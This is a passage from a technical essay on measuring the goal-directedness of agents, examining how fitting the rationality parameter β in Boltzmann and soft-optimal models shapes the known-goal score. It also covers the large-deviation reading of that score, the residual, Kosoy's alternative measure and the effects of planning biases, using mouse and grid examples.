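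It is tempting to say that the soft-optimal agent avoids A because it fears a slip that would leave it with −9. That is a small part of the explanation. A soft value is the sum of the utility the agent can expect, slips included, and a bonus equal to the entropy of its later choices divided by β. At β = 0.5, an agent that has chosen A slips only 0.7% of the time, which lowers A's expected utility from 1 to 0.93. The bonus is 0.08 for A and 1.39 for B. If we keep the slips and leave out the bonus, the agent still prefers A:

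| β | Chance of A: plain softmax | Chance of A: slips, no bonus | Chance of A: soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 47% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 55% | 39% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 58% |

Slips alone would make B the favourite only if β were below about 0.29, where an agent at A takes the bad action more than 5% of the time. At β = 2 slips have almost no effect, so the whole difference between 73% and 58% comes from the bonus.

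*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) describes a case without slips. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and both trails fork later. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches give a 75% chance of success. Karwowski and Douglas consider a policy that chooses each action with the probability that a random runner would have taken it, given that the runner succeeded. A random runner succeeds half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest, so this policy takes the forest 60% of the time. Yet it never takes the branch into the chasm, so it would always have succeeded on the ridge. They call this failure to anticipate one's own later choices *incoherence*.

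The soft-optimal policy makes the same choice if utility is the logarithm of the chance of success and β is 1. The forest has two paths with a weight of ¾ each, and the ridge has one path with a weight of 1. If the runner instead weighted each route by its chance of success, ¾ for the forest and 1 for the ridge, it would take the ridge 57% of the time. Counting paths is appropriate for an agent that values keeping its options open, or for an observer who knows only the agent's average utility, but it poorly describes an agent that only wants to succeed.

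The entropy bonus can be read more charitably as a saving of effort. Ortega and Braun deduct 1/β for each nat by which a choice departs from randomness, to account for the effort of thinking. When β = 0.5, the deduction is 2 per nat. Getting A's second choice right takes 0.65 nats, while B needs no care. After the deduction, A is worth −0.37 and B is worth 0.50, the same gap of 0.87 as between their soft values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route on which a missed connection would cause a long delay. Skalse and Abate think that someone with limited planning ability may prefer the direct train, and that the entropy bonus roughly captures this.

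The two readings agree only if every state offers the same number of actions. If B is followed by one action instead of two identical ones, an agent that saves effort still picks B 61% of the time, because a forced choice also takes no care. The soft-optimal agent, however, now picks A 56% of the time. The bad action after A slightly *raises* A's soft value, from 1 to 1.01, because an extra option never lowers a sum of exponentials. The recursion therefore penalises a state where it is easy to go wrong only relative to a state with more good options. MacDermott and colleagues assume that the list of actions at each step is the same in every state, which avoids the discrepancy as long as the observer can describe the task that way.

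How much the choice of model affects a score depends on the agent. In the A-or-B task, with β fitted for each model, an agent that follows a plain softmax at β = 0.5 scores 0.37 nats under the plain softmax and 0.34 under the soft-optimal model. An agent that is soft-optimal at β = 0.5 scores 0.23 under the plain softmax and 0.28 under the soft-optimal model. The plain softmax fits this second agent poorly because the agent's rare slips require a high β, while its preference for B requires a negative one.

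### Only the product counts

If we multiply the soft Q-function by β, utility appears in the recursion only as βU, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, in long tasks as well as short ones. Pitis concludes that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of utility, and that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers the same problem for people who rate the outputs of AI systems, and says that one can estimate a rater's β only with a calibration reward function, that is, with choices for which the rewards are already known.

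This is awkward for a measure, because a utility function has no natural unit. An observer who values the cheese at +1 and a miss at −1 could just as well have used +2 and −2. MacDermott and colleagues show what happens if β stays at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 with the first utility function and −0.018 with the second. The mouse would seem more goal-directed towards the doubled utility, though the goal is the same. (They go on to give both a MEG of 0.19, but that is the score of the 80% mouse, not of one that never fails.)

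For a mouse that sometimes fails, doubling can have the opposite effect. With β fixed at 1, the 80% mouse gains 0.17 nats over chance under the original utility function and loses 0.13 under the doubled one. Larger values are much worse:

| Success rate | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 10 | Score with fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.43 | −9.3 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.17 | −3.3 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
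| 100% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At β = 10, each wrong move lowers the score by 20 nats, and the 80% mouse makes one in every five trials. The 99% mouse also scores further below the perfect mouse when β is fixed at 10 than when it is fixed at 1, so the choice of β determines how much a rare mistake lowers the score.

In research on inferring rewards from behaviour, the default method in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) sets β to 1, and simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) set it to 10, though their rewards have different scales. A wrong β often does little harm to inferences about what someone wants. The 2022 paper includes a proof that if a person chooses optimally, the true reward function is among those that fit best, whatever β the observer assumes. If the person makes mistakes, setting β too high makes the observer overconfident, and the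 likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows more generally that reward inference tolerates any error in β, under both the plain softmax and the soft-optimal model. An observer who is free to choose the reward function can make up for a wrong β by changing the reward's scale. But Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong model of the environment or *discount factor*, the rate at which the agent values later rewards less, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

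A known-goal score does not tolerate a wrong β in this way. The observer fixes the utility function in advance, including its scale, so rescaling the utilities can't compensate for the error. The score also measures how well the goal fits the behavior, whereas goal inference only requires finding which candidate fits best.

### Fitting β to the agent

MEG avoids the problem because it fits β. If the observer doubles the utilities, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same, so the score does too. (Another way to avoid choosing a single error rate is to average over many.)

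The search for the best β is simple. For a single decision, the log-probability of an action is βU(a) − ln Σ exp(βU(a′)). Its derivative with respect to β is U(a) minus the expected utility of the softmax policy. Averaged over the agent's actions, this gives

slope of the average log-probability = expected utility of the agent − expected utility of the model

The same formula holds for many steps, with the soft-optimal policy as the model and total utility in place of the utility of one action. β should go up if the agent's expected utility is higher than the model's, and down if it is lower. At the best β, the two are equal.

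The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, and the slope is this value minus the model's expected utility. At β = 0 the model's expected utility is 0, so the slope is 0.6 and β should rise. At β = 1 it is 0.76, so the slope is −0.16 and β should fall. The search ends at β = ln 2, or about 0.69, where the model's expected utility is also 0.6. In a longer task, the algorithm of MacDermott and colleagues recomputes the soft Q-function for the current β, then moves β by a small multiple of the difference between the two expected utilities. This requires a record of what the agent did and a way to run the model's policy in the environment.

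The search over β can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, because the average log-probability is concave in β. For a single decision, its second derivative is minus the variance of utility under the model, so it is never positive. The function is flat only when every action has the same utility, and then every value of β gives the uniform policy.

A mouse that never misses has an expected utility of 1, which no finite β can match, so the slope stays positive and β keeps rising. But by β = 5, the score is already within 0.0001 nats of its limit of 0.69.

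MacDermott and colleagues describe the policy at infinite β as choosing uniformly among the best actions, which is exact for a single decision but not always for longer tasks. Suppose two first moves, A and B, are equally good. A leads to a state with two best actions, and B leads to a state with one best action and one bad one. As β grows, the soft-optimal policy's probability of choosing A approaches two thirds, because there are three best paths, two of them through A, and the policy gives each the same probability in the limit. An optimal agent that chose its first move by tossing a coin would score about 0.06 nats lower than it would under a model that predicted an even split.

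### Full marks for failing

If a mouse always runs from the cheese, the slope is negative everywhere, β falls towards minus infinity, and the mouse gets the full score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident. An agent that always defeats a goal is no more likely to be acting by accident than one that always achieves it. The symmetry is also part of their scale invariance, which covers multiplication by negative numbers, so a utility function and its negative get the same score.

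An optional adjustment makes the score negative whenever the agent's expected utility is lower than the uniform policy's, so the mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores −0.69. But the sign depends only on whether the agent did better than chance, not on whether it was trying to, so a mouse that wants the cheese but has confused left with right also scores −0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments may contain a milder case. In CliffWorld, a small grid, the agent has to reach a goal at the end of a row of cliff squares while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They measured policies that take a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. As ε rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8, the known-goal score falls from 0.04 to 0.003 to 0.001. At ε = 0.9 it rises to 0.008, although the policy is even closer to random. A negative β would explain the rise. An agent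 that heads for the goal one step in ten and otherwise moves randomly may fall off the cliff more often than one that always moves randomly, and so do worse than chance. The rise could also occur because the algorithm had not fully converged. If the first explanation is right, the adjusted score would be negative for an agent whose only purposeful steps are towards the goal.

### Could β itself be the score?

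β is supposed to measure how strongly an agent's choices follow value, which sounds a lot like goal-directedness. It also has an advantage over the score in nats, since it does not automatically grow with the number of decisions. Why not report the fitted β and stop there?

The obvious difficulty with β is that it depends on the unit of utility. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has a β of 0.69 if the cheese is worth +1 and a miss −1, but 0.35 if they are worth +2 and −2. One could divide all utilities by the difference between the best and worst outcomes, but then adding a terrible outcome that agents almost never meet would change the β of every agent in the task. β also has no upper limit. With utilities of +1 and −1, it is 2.3 for a mouse that succeeds 99% of the time, 3.5 for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, and infinite for any mouse that happens to succeed in all of ten recorded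 trials.

Even with the unit fixed, the estimate of β depends on the error model. In the A-or-B task, an agent that follows a plain softmax at β = 2 picks A 73% of the time and almost never slips. The soft-optimal model fits this agent almost as well, but at β = 3.4, because the higher value offsets the bonus that model gives B for having two good paths. β values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same recursion.

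The most serious difficulty is that a low β can result from the observer's mistake about what the agent values, rather than from the agent's unreliability. Suppose a mouse chooses among a piece of cheese, a crumb and an empty corner, which it values at 1, 0.8 and −1. If it is a perfect softmax agent with β = 2, it takes the cheese 59% of the time, the crumb 40% and the corner 1%. An observer who believes the crumb is worth 0 to the mouse will interpret most of its trips to the crumb as errors. The best fit is then β = 1.01, about half the true value, and the score falls from 0.37 to 0.27 nats, even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

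The same thing happens if the observer has the utilities right but the agent's way of planning wrong. If β is fixed, the mismatch distorts the inferred rewards instead, as simulations in *Human irrationality* show. With β fixed at 10, the observer inferred the rewards of agents with various biases while assuming that they were Boltzmann-rational. This wrong assumption harmed the inferences far more than differences between the biases did when the observer knew the bias. One simulated agent looked only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a better one farther away. A Boltzmann-rational agent would have made that trip only if the distant reward was not much better, so the observer got the agent's preferences wrong.

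A known-goal score holds the utilities fixed and fits only β. Suppose the better reward is worth 2 more than the nearby one, and the agent can see it in four trials out of five. An agent that always takes the best reward it can see then has a fitted β of 0.69, the same value as for the mouse that errs at random in one trial out of five and the mouse that errs only by lamplight.

Models of people probably usually have some misfit of this kind. Skalse and Abate cite evidence of observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models of error. They also note that most of these models assume a constant discount factor, while behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. A person's fitted β would then reflect both how often they make mistakes and how badly the model describes their planning, in unknown proportions.

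Within a single task and for a single utility function, β ranks agents sensibly, because the expected utility of the soft-optimal policy never falls as β rises. This follows from the concavity of the fit, and Pitis proves a version for tasks with discounting. But fitting β means matching the agent's expected utility, so β ranks agents in the same order as their expected utilities. An observer who already knows that the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time learns nothing more from being told that its β is 0.69.

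## What the fitted score keeps of a policy

Once the observer has stated a utility function, the best-fitting β and the known-goal score in nats both depend on the policy only through its expected utility. This is true of the score even though it is computed by comparing the model's predictions with every choice the agent makes. Two agents that achieve the goal equally well on average therefore get the same score, however differently they behave.

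### Why the rest of the policy cancels out

The soft-optimal policy gives action a in state s the log-probability

ln π_β(a | s) = β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected value of the utility gained now plus V of the next state. For an agent that passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the log-probabilities of its successive actions are therefore, on average,

β · [U₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)]

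β · [U₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₂)]

and so on until the last decision, after which V is 0. When we add these up, each V(s₂), V(s₃) and so on appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the utilities and the first soft value remain:

average log-probability = β × expected utility − β × average of V(s₁)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, and V depends only on β, the utility function and the environment. The uniform policy's log-probability is also constant, as long as the number of actions at each step is the same in every state; otherwise it would depend on which states the agent visited. So for every β, the agent's policy affects the fit only through its expected utility, and this remains true when β is chosen to maximize the fit.

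The A-or-B task from the previous section shows how much can cancel. A leads to a choice between +1 and −9, and B leads to a choice between two actions worth 0.5 each. Here are three agents with an expected utility of 0.5:

- One always picks B and then always the same action.
- Another always picks B and then tosses a coin.
- The last always picks A and then takes the bad action 5% of the time.

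The best fit for all three agents is β = 0.29. At that value, the soft-optimal policy gives a probability of 36.0% to A followed by the good action, 1.9% to A followed by the bad one, and 31.1% to each path through B. Each agent's average log-probability is −1.17, against −1.39 under the uniform policy. All three therefore score 0.22 nats, even though the last agent never goes where the other two always go.

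The same fact follows from the gradient formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to fit β. The slope of the fit is the agent's expected utility minus the model's, and at β = 0 the gain over chance is zero. Adding up the slope from β = 0 to the best β gives the score, and at no point does this calculation use anything else about the agent. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the expected utility is 0.6 and the model's is tanh β, so the score is the area between them from 0 to ln 2:

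0.6 × ln 2 − ln cosh(ln 2) = 0.416 − 0.223 = 0.193

Inverse reinforcement learning has a more general version of this result. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the gradient of the log-likelihood as the difference between the average features of the demonstrations and those of the model. Two sets of demonstrations with the same average features therefore provide the same evidence about the agent's reward function. MEG for a stated goal is the case with a single feature, the utility itself.

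The area also shows how the score changes with performance. If the agent's expected utility equals the uniform policy's, the best β and the score are both 0. As expected utility rises above that level, the gap between agent and model widens and the best β moves further from zero, so the score rises. The score also rises as expected utility falls below that level, where the best β is negative. MacDermott recalled this property, without proof, when a reader questioned the measure online.

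MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for example if they differ only in their action in the start state and so spend their time in different regions. Under the formula, their scores for a stated goal differ only if that one action changes the expected utility of everything that follows.

### How surprising the result would be from a random agent

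For a single decision, the score is the rate at which random choice becomes less likely to produce an equally good record as the record gets longer. This interpretation doesn't assume Boltzmann rationality.

Suppose a random agent makes N independent choices among n actions, and we want the probability that its average utility reaches some level u above chance. Let

ψ(β) = ln [(1/n) · Σ exp(β · U(a))]

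For any positive β, the average of exp(β × total utility) over random records is exp(N · ψ(β)). Every record that reaches the level contributes at least exp(βNu) to that average, weighted by its probability. The probability of reaching the level therefore can't exceed

exp(−N · [βu − ψ(β)])

This bound holds for every positive β, and it is tightest where βu − ψ(β) is largest. But the largest value of βu − ψ(β) is exactly MEG, so the bound is exp(−N × MEG). In 1938, the mathematician Harald Cramér proved that bounds of this kind have the right exponential rate, which is now known as the *large-deviation rate*. For the 80% mouse, the numbers are:

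| Trials | Chance that coin-tossing succeeds at least 80% of the time | −ln of that chance, per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.291 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.213 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.196 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁸³⁹ | 0.193 |

The last column approaches the mouse's score of 0.193. MacDermott and colleagues informally describe MEG as a measure of how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and that description is exact here. The derivation uses β only to find the tightest bound, so β need not describe anything about the mouse.

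If a task has many steps but no chance events, the same argument works with complete paths in place of actions. With chance events, the argument no longer gives an equality, because a random agent might also do well by luck. The soft-optimal model lets the agent change the probabilities of its actions but not those of chance events, so the score can be higher than the large-deviation rate but never lower.

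This reading explains why the maximum score depends on how many ways there are to do well. If k of n actions are tied for best, a random agent picks one of them with probability k/n, and an agent that always picks one of them scores ln(n/k). With a single best action, this is ln n. If every action is equally good, it is 0, which makes sense because an agent can't be said to pursue a goal that every action achieves.

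MacDermott and colleagues ran a similar test in their windy grid, CliffWorld. They widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and computed an optimal policy's score for each width. The score fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and then 16.8, but rose to 18.9 at four squares. They explain the fall in much the same way, saying that when more policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

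### Regular agents that score zero

One mouse, much like the lamp mouse, always goes the wrong way in one of five equally likely situations. It has the same expected utility as a mouse that goes the wrong way at random in 20% of trials, so both score 0.19.

A more extreme case is a mouse that always turns right. The cheese is on the right half the time, so this mouse does exactly as well as one that tosses a coin, and its known-goal score is 0. That seems fair, since nothing in its behaviour suggests an interest in cheese.

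It is less clear how to judge an agent that always takes the middle of three actions worth 0, 1 and 2. It earns 1, the average of the three, so it also scores 0. It always avoids the worst action, which a random agent does only two times in three, but it never takes the best one. An agent that takes the worst action half the time and the best one half the time scores 0 as well, so for the stated goal, the score doesn't distinguish either agent from one that picks at random.

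### The residual

A policy's total non-randomness is the entropy of the uniform policy minus the policy's own entropy. It is the score that an observer would get by predicting the agent with its own policy, so no goal hypothesis can do better. The difference is the *residual*, the non-random structure that the best-fitting soft-optimal policy fails to predict:

total non-randomness = known-goal score + residual

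The residual is the average of ln π(a | s) − ln π_β(a | s) over the agent's behaviour, where π is the agent's policy and π_β is the model's policy at the best-fitting β. It is never negative, because no other policy predicts an agent better than its own. The agent and the best-fitting model have the same expected utility, so the model predicts the agent as well, on average, as it predicts itself. The score is therefore the entropy of the uniform policy minus that of the model, and the residual is the entropy of the model minus that of the agent. This reflects a duality between maximising likelihood and maximising entropy under constraints, which Gleave and Toyer prove for rewards that are linear in their parameters.

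With actions worth 0, 1 and 2, the total divides as follows:

| Probabilities of the actions worth 0, 1 and 2 | Expected utility | Known-goal score | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
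| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The three policies with an expected utility of 1.5 have the same score, but only the one that follows a softmax has no residual. The policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 is close to a softmax, and has a residual of 0.05 nats only because it takes the worst action as often as the middle one. Both mice have a score of 0.19, but the mouse that fails in one situation out of five also has a residual of 0.50, which brings its total to 0.69, while the mouse that fails at random has no residual.

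We suggest reporting the residual next to the score, as a check for systematic structure. A low score with a residual near zero means that the agent behaves almost at random, at least under the observer's description of its situations. A low score with a large residual means that the agent does something regular that the goal hypothesis doesn't explain, so the low score doesn't show that the agent is undirected.

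The check needs more data than the score, because the residual requires the probability of each action in each state, while the score requires only the agent's average utility. Suppose the observer records 100 trials of the mouse that fails at random and estimates a separate success rate for each of five situations. Chance differences between these rates will produce a spurious residual of about 0.02 nats on average, and a value above 0.05 would come up about one time in twenty. The other mouse's residual of 0.50 would be obvious long before 100 trials. In a large task, though, an agent may visit most states only once or never, and the observer then has to make assumptions about which states are alike.

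The residual also depends on what the observer records. If the observer doesn't record whether the lamp is on, the lamp mouse appears to slip at random, and the total and the score are both 0.19, which leaves a residual of zero. A zero residual therefore doesn't show that the errors are random. It also gives little support to the softmax in tasks as simple as the mouse's, because a suitable β can match any success rate exactly.

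One can't tell from a large residual where the structure comes from. The agent that always takes the middle action might want the best outcome but hold a false belief about which action leads to it. It might also prefer moderate outcomes, or be a machine with a single working lever. In all three cases, the score is 0 and the residual is 1.10. If the score is only a measure of fit, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue, the residual is only the lack of fit. To tell the cases apart, one would have to change the task. If the observer swaps the values of the actions and lets the agent see the change, an agent that prefers moderate outcomes should move to the action that now has the middle value, while the machine will keep pulling the same lever. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

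Even random slips can leave a residual if they don't follow a softmax. In CliffWorld, the known-goal score was 37.8 nats for an optimal policy but only 2.4 for a policy that replaces one step in ten with a random move. If there are four moves, the second policy still takes the best one 92.5% of the time and has 75% of the non-randomness of a policy that never slips. Assuming the two experiments are comparable and the algorithm converged, nearly all of that non-randomness ends up in the residual. The policy slips as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas a softmax agent would slip least where a slip would lose the most reward.

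### A measure without a model of mistakes

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed measures of agency that require no assumption about how agents err. *PreDCA*, an explanation of Kosoy's alignment proposal of that name, gives the version for a given utility function. The measure is the negative logarithm of the share of randomly drawn policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as the agent.

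If the random policies choose uniformly among actions worth 0, 1 and 2, the two measures compare as follows:

| Agent | Known-goal score | −ln of the share doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always takes the middle action | 0 | 0.41 |
| Always takes the worst action | 1.10 | 0 |

Reliable failure does not raise an agent's score on Kosoy's measure. For a single choice, the score depends only on how the actions rank. If the middle action were worth 1.9 instead of 1, the agent that always takes it would have a known-goal score of 0.30, but two thirds of random policies would still do at least as well.

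The measures can agree in larger tasks. Suppose the mouse faces many distinct situations, and each random policy picks a direction for each situation by coin toss. The share of random policies that succeed in at least 80% of situations then equals the probability in the table of coin-tossing records, with situations in place of trials. Per situation, Kosoy's measure gives 0.29 with ten situations and 0.21 with a hundred, and it approaches the mouse's MEG of 0.19 as the number grows. Counting uniformly random policies thus gives the Boltzmann score in the limit, without assuming anything about the agent's errors.

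In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), however, Kosoy draws policies from a *Solomonoff prior* rather than uniformly. This prior makes a policy more probable the shorter the computer program that produces it. Comments on *PreDCA* explain a problem with uniform draws when the goal is unknown. An observer could pick a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the agent took. Specifying one more action makes the utility function slightly longer, but if there are many actions to choose from, it also makes a random policy much less likely to match, so the contrived goal's score keeps improving. Kosoy avoids this by using the Solomonoff prior and subtracting a penalty for the complexity of the goal and of the agent's assumed beliefs.

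The simplicity prior also changes which policies score highly. A mouse that finds the cheese in all of a thousand trials has a total MEG of 693 nats. But a very short program that always moves towards the cheese does just as well, so the mouse scores low on Kosoy's measure however many trials it completes. MEG measures how much evidence there is against random choice, while Kosoy's measure is closer to how hard it would be to find a policy that performs as well. Kosoy's measure can't be computed exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

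The variant that Kosoy slightly prefers replaces the share of policies with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent. For any computable agent, that program can't be much longer than the agent's shortest description. Kosoy therefore interprets the measure as roughly the number of bits in the agent's description that contribute to its agency. This resembles the division into score and residual. A program for the lamp mouse needs extra bits to make it run away when the lamp is on, but those bits don't add to the measure because a shorter program without them succeeds more often.

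If the goal and the agent's beliefs are given, Kosoy's measure also depends on the policy only through its expected utility. Like MEG, it can't distinguish the lamp mouse from a mouse that slips at random. Removing the softmax is therefore not enough to preserve the policy's structure, which is lost in any measure that scores an agent solely by the utility it achieves.

When the goal is known, the Boltzmann assumption isn't needed to rank agents that do better than chance in a given task, because expected utility already ranks them in the same order. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness without a softmax. It places an agent's expected performance on a scale from 0, for a baseline that makes no use of the agent's capabilities, to 1, for full use of them. If the mouse is capable of never missing and the baseline is a coin toss, an 80%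 success rate gives 0.6 on this scale and 28% of the maximum MEG, while a 90% success rate gives 0.8 and 53%.

The softmax thus provides a scale for measuring evidence against random choice. This scale is meaningful even if the agent's own errors look nothing like a softmax, because the large-deviation argument assumes random choice only for the imaginary agent used for comparison. Used this way, the score doesn't require a justification from psychology or economics.

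The Boltzmann assumption determines which fact about the agent the score preserves. An observer who chooses it counts only average success as evidence of the stated goal and ignores regularities in how the agent fails. A model in which all inferior actions are equally likely would instead preserve how often the agent takes the best action, and would ignore how bad its mistakes are. Switching from one model to the other could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents without any change in their behaviour.

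## Which goal-pursuers lose score when the goal is known

The known-goal score depends on an agent's policy only through its expected utility, so an error changes the score only if it changes expected utility. We can therefore predict how an imperfect agent will score from how its errors affect its expected utility and how the result compares with the expected utility of random choice.

*Human irrationality* sorts errors by the part of planning that goes wrong. A perfect planner values each action at the reward it brings now plus the value of what follows, and takes the action with the highest total. A flawed planner may fail to choose that action, misjudge where an action leads, distort the rewards, add them up wrongly over time, or discount later ones too steeply. Boltzmann rationality assumes that all errors are of the first kind.

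### Rare slips with heavy costs

Suppose an agent has four actions, worth 0, −1, −1 and −100. It takes the best one 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, as it would if it acted at random in one trial out of ten and perfectly in the rest. Its score is 0.21 nats out of a possible 1.39. The best-fitting softmax, at β = 0.029, describes a very different agent:

| Value of the action | Agent | Best-fitting softmax |
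|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| −1 | 2.5% | 32.4% |
| −1 | 2.5% | 32.4% |
| −100 | 2.5% | 1.9% |

A softmax treats large mistakes as far rarer than small ones. To predict the best action 92.5% of the time, β would have to be about 3.2. The action worth −100 would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁹, and the prediction would lose about 320 nats each time the agent took it. Fitting lowers β to avoid these losses, but at such a low β the softmax gives actions worth 0 and −1 nearly the same probability. A model in which all slips are equally likely gives this agent a score of 1.04 nats.

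If we change only the value of the worst action, the agent's behaviour stays the same but its score doesn't:

| Value of the worst action | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.04 |
| −10 | 0.57 |
| −100 | 0.21 |
| −1,000 | 0.20 |

In the limit, the score depends only on how often the agent avoids the disaster, and no longer on how reliably it chooses 0 over −1. The agent avoids the disaster 97.5% of the time, against 75% for random choice, which gives a score of 0.20 nats.

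The agent's MEG is only 15% of the maximum, which seems low given how much it achieves. Random choice averages −25.5, perfect choice 0, and this agent −2.55, so it gets 90% of the available improvement over random choice. On the linear scale of *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, it would score 0.9 if it were capable of never slipping.

The softmax may be roughly right for agents that take more care when more is at stake, as a person does when walking along a ledge rather than a pavement. But errors caused by a tremor, a faulty sensor or a fixed rate of random exploration don't become rarer when a mistake would have worse consequences. An agent that makes such errors gets too low a score, though the score stays above zero and β keeps the right sign.

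### Taking the near reward

Short-sightedness can do worse damage. Suppose an agent can end up with 0, 1 or 10, but the 10 is several steps away and the agent looks only one step ahead, so it always takes the quick 1. Random choice would do better, averaging 3.67, so the best-fitting β is negative, at −0.22. The fitted model assigns a probability of 52% to the worthless option, 42% to the 1 and only 6% to the 10. With a negative β and a score of 0.23 out of 1.10, the agent is measured as weakly avoiding its own goal.

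The result depends on a reward that the agent never sees:

| Value of the distant option | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.09 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| 100 | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The agent takes the option worth 1 in every row. This choice scores as moderate pursuit of the goal when the distant option is worth 1.1, as random behavior when it is worth 2, and as increasingly consistent avoidance of the goal as its value rises above 2.

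An agent's policy can fit a reward function closely and still get a low score. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* simulates an agent in a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares. The researchers lowered the agent's discount factor and compared its policy with the soft-optimal policies for many reward functions. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the same quantity as the residual. At least some reward functions fitted the short-sighted policies closely. With a discount factor of 0.1, the gap was close to zero, and all the reward functions fitted about equally well. But a policy that fits every reward function is probably almost uniform, and an almost uniform policy has a score near zero. The researchers also allowed only positive values of β, so the agent that always takes the 1 instead of the 10 would have had a β of practically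 zero in their set-up.

Errors in adding up rewards can have a similar effect. *Human irrationality* models people who judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasts. If such an agent can choose nothing, three rewards of 5 in a row, or a single reward of 8, it takes the 8, because no single reward in the sequence is as large. The three options have total values of 0, 15 and 8. The agent's choice is barely above their average of 7.67, so it scores only 0.001 out of 1.10.

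A chess player is an example of an agent whose foresight is limited but still useful. The online essay *Goal-directedness* argues that a player who usually loses to a stronger opponent may look as if it were trying to lose. MEG is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the player with random moves. Suppose a master always answers a given position in the same way, and random moves beat this master once in a million games. If we ignore differences in the number of legal moves, a player who wins one game in ten scores about 1.06 nats per game, well below the maximum of 13.8 but clearly positive. But a player who never beats the master scores practically zero, even if its moves are much better than random, because the utility function counts only wins.

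### Wrong maps

As we saw, a mouse that has confused left with right gets the maximum score for avoiding the cheese it wants. The same happens with any number of doors with different values if the mouse's map exactly reverses their order, because the mouse then always picks the worst door.

Other wrong maps make the agent look random. Suppose the cheese is behind one of n doors and the mouse's map is shifted by one, so it always opens the door next to the right one. It never gets the cheese, while a random mouse gets it one time in n. The mouse's score is ln[n/(n − 1)], which is 0.69 with two doors, 0.29 with four and 0.01 with a hundred, while the maximum score rises from 0.69 to 1.39 to 4.61. With more doors, never finding the cheese is weaker evidence of avoiding it, because random mice seldom find it either.

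Behaviour alone can't distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse with a reversed map from a cheese-avoiding mouse with a correct one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why. It describes an agent as a reward function together with a *planner*, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. For every such pair there is another with the opposite reward function and a planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, and the two pairs behave identically. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, and neither does a preference for simple explanations, because the pairs are about equally complex. The score is 0.69 for both mice, so it leaves open which goal each one has. Adding the optional minus sign amounts to assuming that any agent that does worse than chance wants to.

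Agents can also misjudge risk. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes simulated agents on a grid where moves sometimes fail and carry the agent sideways. An overconfident agent, which exaggerated the chance of the most likely outcome, took the shortest path past a large area of penalties. An underconfident agent made a long detour around penalties it would probably never have hit.

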